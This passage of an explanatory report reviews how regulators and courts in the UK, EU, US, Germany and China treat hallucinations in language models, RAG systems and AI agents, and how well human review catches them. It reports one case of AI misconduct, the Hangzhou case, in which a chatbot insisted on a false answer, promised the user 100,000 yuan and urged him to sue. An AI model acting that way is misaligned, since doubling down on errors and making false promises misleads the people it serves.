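The table summarises what each body writes in its discussion of accuracy or hallucination.

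| Body | Methods named | Why errors remain | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | RAG and chain of thought | Models predict text by probability | None |
| DRCF | None | Agents combine several imperfect sources and pass errors on | None |
| Datenschutzkonferenz | RAG | Documents, search and the language model can all fail | Guidance on a binding law |
| EDPS | None | Even good training data do not prevent false outputs | Advice on a binding law |
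| NIST | RAG | Models reproduce statistical patterns | Voluntary |

None of these bodies warns about all three methods. The claim that regulators consider CoVe or debate insufficient is an inference, mostly from the ICO's argument about probability. The inference is reasonable because both methods use the same kind of model, but it is not a regulator's finding. None of these documents endorses CoVe or debate, either.

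### How well the regulators' reasons fit the evidence

Regulators most often expect a remaining risk because models work by probability. This correctly describes how models write but is a weak explanation of their errors, since a model can choose words by probability and still be right almost every time. After reviewing its answers, Gemini 3 Pro solved all the logic puzzles in Stav and colleagues' test, which is hard to reconcile with the ICO's broad claim that models do not reach conclusions through reason. Always picking the most probable word would make a model's answers more consistent, but the model would still repeat any false information in its weights.

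The ICO's argument also doesn't help an organisation decide what to fix. Missing facts, guesses and reading errors need different remedies, but the argument applies equally to all three because they all come from models that work by probability.

The four weak points the German authorities identify are more useful because an organisation can test each one. Lewis and colleagues' test with an old copy of Wikipedia gives especially strong support to the authorities' warning about outdated documents.

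The authorities' concern that models will ignore the documents has weaker support. In *ClashEval*, following a bad document was a much bigger problem than ignoring a good one. Instructing a model to answer only from the sources could make that bigger problem worse, by discouraging the model from using correct knowledge that contradicts them. This is a reason to combine the instruction with the regular document checks that the authorities also require.

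Some experimental evidence supports the authorities' caution about web search. In Nishisako and colleagues' cancer study, GPT-4 hallucinated with Google results but not when the cancer centre's website was its only source, partly because it then declined every question the website did not cover. But web search reduced average hallucination rates in *HalluHard*, so it does not necessarily make answers less accurate than using no documents. The authorities are concerned with whether the organisation has checked its sources, and even a low average error rate does not show that it has.

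The warnings about cascading errors are well founded when one agent acts on another's conclusion and nobody returns to the original evidence, but they do not apply equally to every multi-agent system. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues tested, every agent could return to the original question, and hallucinations decreased along the chain. The DRCF also lists outside tools as a possible cause of errors, though a search tool can supply a missing fact.

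The EDPS relies on human review in its CV example, but reviewers can also miss many errors, as the recheck of RAGTruth's annotations showed. Comparing a short summary with a CV is probably easier than annotating RAGTruth's responses. An institution could test its reviewers by adding a few known errors to the summaries and counting how many they catch.

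## What the law requires of those who deploy these systems

Most of the legal duties that apply when a language model gives a false answer are older than language models. A business has to tell its customers the truth and supervise its work whether it uses software or staff, and adding RAG or automated checks does not release it from either duty. These safeguards can still matter in a dispute, because liability under some rules depends on whether the business took reasonable care, though under others it depends only on whether the statement was false.

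### Consumer law: the business answers for its agent

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer protection law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. It says a business is responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks the law can face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to impose such penalties without first going to court, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Although the guidance is not legally binding, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), businesses must follow the consumer law behind it.

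The CMA expects a business to test its agent before using it, to have a person actively check its decisions, and to correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable customers. The business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if knowing this might affect their decisions.

In one CMA example that is particularly useful for firms already using RAG, an agent handling refund requests does not always take account of the shop's extended returns policy. Suppose the normal limit is 30 days, the shop extends it to 60 for Christmas presents, and the retriever finds only the normal rule. The agent would refuse a valid refund on day 40, and a faithfulness check would not catch the mistake. The CMA suggests refining the agent's prompts and workflows, but here the shop would probably have to fix the documents or the retriever.

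The law also covers omissions. A business must answer questions about prices, products and rights accurately, and must give customers all the information they need to make an informed decision. Most hallucination rates ignore missing information, so an agent can score well on them and still mislead people. An agent that abstains from every question about cancellation will never misstate the terms, but the CMA also warns businesses not to make it difficult for customers to exercise their rights. Such an agent needs a quick way to pass the customer to a person.

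Another example in the guidance is a service that searches for the cheapest deals. It should disclose how much of the market it covered, what data it searched and any important limits on the results. Few RAG products tell users this much about their document collections.

### Legal services: a real citation is not enough

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, updated its guidance *Effective supervision* on 12 June 2026. In a short passage on AI, the SRA now asks firms to subject AI output to "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" and to keep an authorised person ultimately responsible for the work. The guidance adds no new rules, because solicitors already had to supervise work done for their clients.

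On 17 August, the SRA issued a sharper warning, *Misuse of AI* (2026). It had received 42 reports of possible AI misuse in the year to July, according to New Law Journal. The SRA told solicitors to make sure that every case they cite in court is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. Solicitors who ignore the warning risk disciplinary action.

A legal research tool that links its citations to a database can largely settle whether a case exists and where to find it, but it cannot be trusted to establish that the case supports the argument. Lexis+ AI, for example, cited a Missouri decision as authority for a law the court had struck down. The decision was real, so a solicitor would have to read it to discover the error.

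The SRA relies on several English judgments. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court considered cases in which lawyers had submitted false citations, and referred the solicitor and barrister in *Ayinde* to their regulators. It reminded lawyers that they are personally responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whichever tools they use. The SRA concludes that relying on AI output would not be a suitable defence. In *BCP v A Mother* (2026), an unregistered barrister included hallucinations in her submissions. The court found that she had misled it, but accepted that she had not meant to.

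Automated checking does not change this position. In an earlier report on AI, the SRA warned solicitors not to trust AI to "judge its own accuracy", according to Legal Futures' *SRA*. The SRA did not name Chain-of-Verification, but that method has a model judge its own accuracy by answering questions about its own draft.

Under the SRA's supervision guidance, a supervisor may review only a small sample of standardised, low-risk work, but the sample should include work that the junior colleague has *not* asked the supervisor to look at. The SRA wrote this about people, but applied to software, it means that a firm should review some of the answers its automated checker accepted as well as those it flagged. In the cardiology test, a reviewer who looked only at the rejected claims would have missed every error among the accepted ones.

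One of the SRA's fictional case studies closely resembles the problem of an outdated document in a RAG system. A conveyancing firm gives its paralegals a template for advising clients on a housing developer's leases. The developer changes its standard terms, but nobody updates the template, and the paralegals don't realise that they should read the leases too. The supervising partner never samples their work. The firm gives wrong advice for more than five years and receives a £15,000 fine.

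When a system checks a draft by sending questions to an outside search engine, it may also reveal a client's name or details of the case. The SRA allows firms to enter client information into AI systems only with suitable contractual, technical and organisational safeguards, so a firm needs to know where each step of the check sends its data.

### Finance: binding supervision, optional methods

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *GenAI* states that existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. The main one is Rule 3110, which requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business.

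FINRA words most of its advice on AI as things firms "may want to consider". It suggests that firms test for accuracy and reliability, have people review outputs, check regularly for errors, log prompts and outputs, and record which model version they used and when. A firm can choose other methods, but one that does none of this may struggle to show that its supervision is reasonably designed.

The most common use of generative AI among FINRA's members is summarising documents and extracting information from them, so faithfulness errors are a central concern. Suppose a client's file states that she wants low-risk investments, but the summary describes her as comfortable with moderate risk. An adviser who reads only the summary could recommend an unsuitable fund. To investigate the error, the firm would need to know which passages the model received. If it logs only the client's question and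 the final answer, it cannot tell whether the retriever missed the statement or the model misread it. Like the ICO, FINRA warns that the multi-step reasoning of agents can make outcomes hard to trace.

Recording the model version matters because an update can make a product worse at abstaining, as happened between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A firm that tested its system on the old version would have to retest it on the new one.

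### The EU AI Act: accuracy and oversight for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside this category.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout its life, but it sets no maximum error rate. The provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the metrics used. The metrics matter to a buyer as much as the figure, because the same system can have a far lower error rate per claim than per answer.

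The Act's drafters expected some errors to remain despite these requirements. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk is acceptable. Article 14 requires human oversight, in particular where risks "persist despite the application of other requirements", as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Overseers must be able to interpret the system's output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests.

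Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The Act's broad definition of input data probably covers the documents in a RAG collection. An employer that lets a high-risk system search the company's hiring rules could not blame the provider if a rule was outdated.

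A deployer can also become a provider. If a company connects a general chatbot to a collection of CVs and uses it to rank applicants, it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25, the company may then have to meet the provider's duties, including those on accuracy.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start for most systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives two new dates:

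- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices

Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities as the reasons. A type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the language model in a RAG system would count as such a change.

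Some lighter duties already apply. The Act's transparency rules have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. Providers and deployers must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the amendment, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, so the duty now concerns their efforts rather than the result, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

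### What courts have decided about false statements

Courts in China, the United States and Germany have ruled on false statements by general chatbots, with different results.

| Court | Defendant | Did the court weigh the safeguards? | Were reasonable measures a defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Internet Court, 2025 | A Chinese chatbot developer | Yes | Yes |
| Superior Court in Georgia, US, 2025 | OpenAI | Yes | Yes, against the claim of negligence |
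| Hamburg Regional Court, 2025 | xAI | No | No |

In the Hangzhou case, a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes the court's reasoning, based on a summary the court published in December 2025.

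The court first decided that the promise did not bind the company, because a chatbot has no legal personality under Chinese law, the company had not used it to express an intention to pay, and the user could not reasonably rely on its offer. The court then treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, which meant the company would be liable only if it was at fault, a condition that product liability would not have required.

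The court judged whether the company was at fault by examining what the company had done to prevent errors. The company had displayed clear warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. It had also completed the required security assessments and presented evidence of several layers of safeguards. Chinese rules require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require every answer to be right, and the court considered reviewing every answer technically unfeasible. It dismissed the claim, also noting that the user had suffered no actual harm, and neither side appealed.

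Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, cites RAG among the safeguards that have helped Chinese providers defend such claims. The published account of the Hangzhou case does not specify which technical safeguards the company used, so it is weak evidence about RAG. The court asked for industry-standard measures that bring reliability up to the market average, and for more in fields such as healthcare. That standard could become stricter as retrieval becomes normal, and a provider without it may find it harder to show reasonable care.

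China's Supreme People's Court has since adopted a similar approach for the whole country. Under its opinions of 7 September 2026, liability for harm caused by AI generally depends on fault, and judges are to consider the measures a company took and how far it could foresee and control the risk. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinions guide courts in applying existing law and do not create new law.

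The United States has no nationwide standard of this kind, so state courts apply their own law. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money. The journalist found that this was false and did not publish it. In May 2025 the Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It considered the company's warnings to users and its work to reduce errors, and found no evidence of negligence. It also found that Walters could not recover damages. A developer would have a harder time winning a case in which someone believed a false accusation and acted on it.

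In the Hamburg case, xAI's chatbot Grok had posted on X that taxpayers fund the German campaign group Campact. Campact denied this, and in September 2025 the court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because Grok's account had published it. German law does not require fault for this kind of injunction, so even excellent safeguards would not have been a defence. Safeguards could matter if Campact claimed damages, which normally require fault.

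Much of the disagreement between these courts therefore comes from what the claimants wanted. The first two asked for money and had to show fault, while Campact asked the court to stop a false statement.

All three defendants had developed the chatbots themselves, which limits how far the rulings apply to other businesses. A customer who asks an airline's own agent about its refund policy has much more reason to rely on the answer than someone who asks a general chatbot about a university, who has reason to check with the university. Under the CMA's guidance, the airline would be responsible for the agent's mistake as it would for an employee's, and a general warning that AI can be wrong would probably not help the airline much.

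### How much human review can achieve

The CMA, the SRA, FINRA and the AI Act all rely on people to catch the errors that remain, but none of them sets a target for how many errors reviewers should catch. If Yu and colleagues' later recheck is right, RAGTruth's annotators found at most about 60% of the hallucination cases, even though they had the source documents and were looking specifically for unsupported statements. An employee who reviews AI answers between other tasks may well do worse, although a lawyer who knows the field could do better.

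Better systems can make reviewers less careful. People who trust an automated system more are less likely to notice its failures, and they come to trust a system that is usually right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, leaving 20. The firm then improves its retriever, which cuts the wrong answers to 25. If the reviewer relaxes and catches only 20% of them, 20 errors still get through.

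The AI Act addresses automation bias mainly by requiring awareness of it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that this is inadequate because the bias also depends on a system's design and the setting in which people use it. A reviewer who has two minutes per answer and a large "approve" button will probably miss errors however well trained she is. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar objection, that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

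Another objection is that careful review uses up the time the tool saves. Suppose CoCounsel does one of Thomson Reuters' six-hour test tasks in eight minutes and produces a memo that cites 20 cases. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each case, the whole job takes about three and a half hours instead of six. At 18 minutes per case, the saving disappears. Some judgments take longer than that to read, but the lawyer may need only a few pages if the tool links to the right passage, so precise citations can save more time than a faster draft.

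Review also takes more time per error found as systems improve. If checking an answer takes five minutes, checking 1,000 answers takes about 83 hours. If 100 of those answers are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, the firm spends about 1.4 hours for each error it finds. If only 20 are wrong, it spends almost seven. Seven hours is reasonable for keeping a false citation out of court, but few shops would spend that long to correct a minor mistake about a product. The SRA already lets supervisors check less when the work is routine and the possible harm is small. A firm that follows this approach needs to measure its error rate first to know how many mistakes it is choosing to let through.
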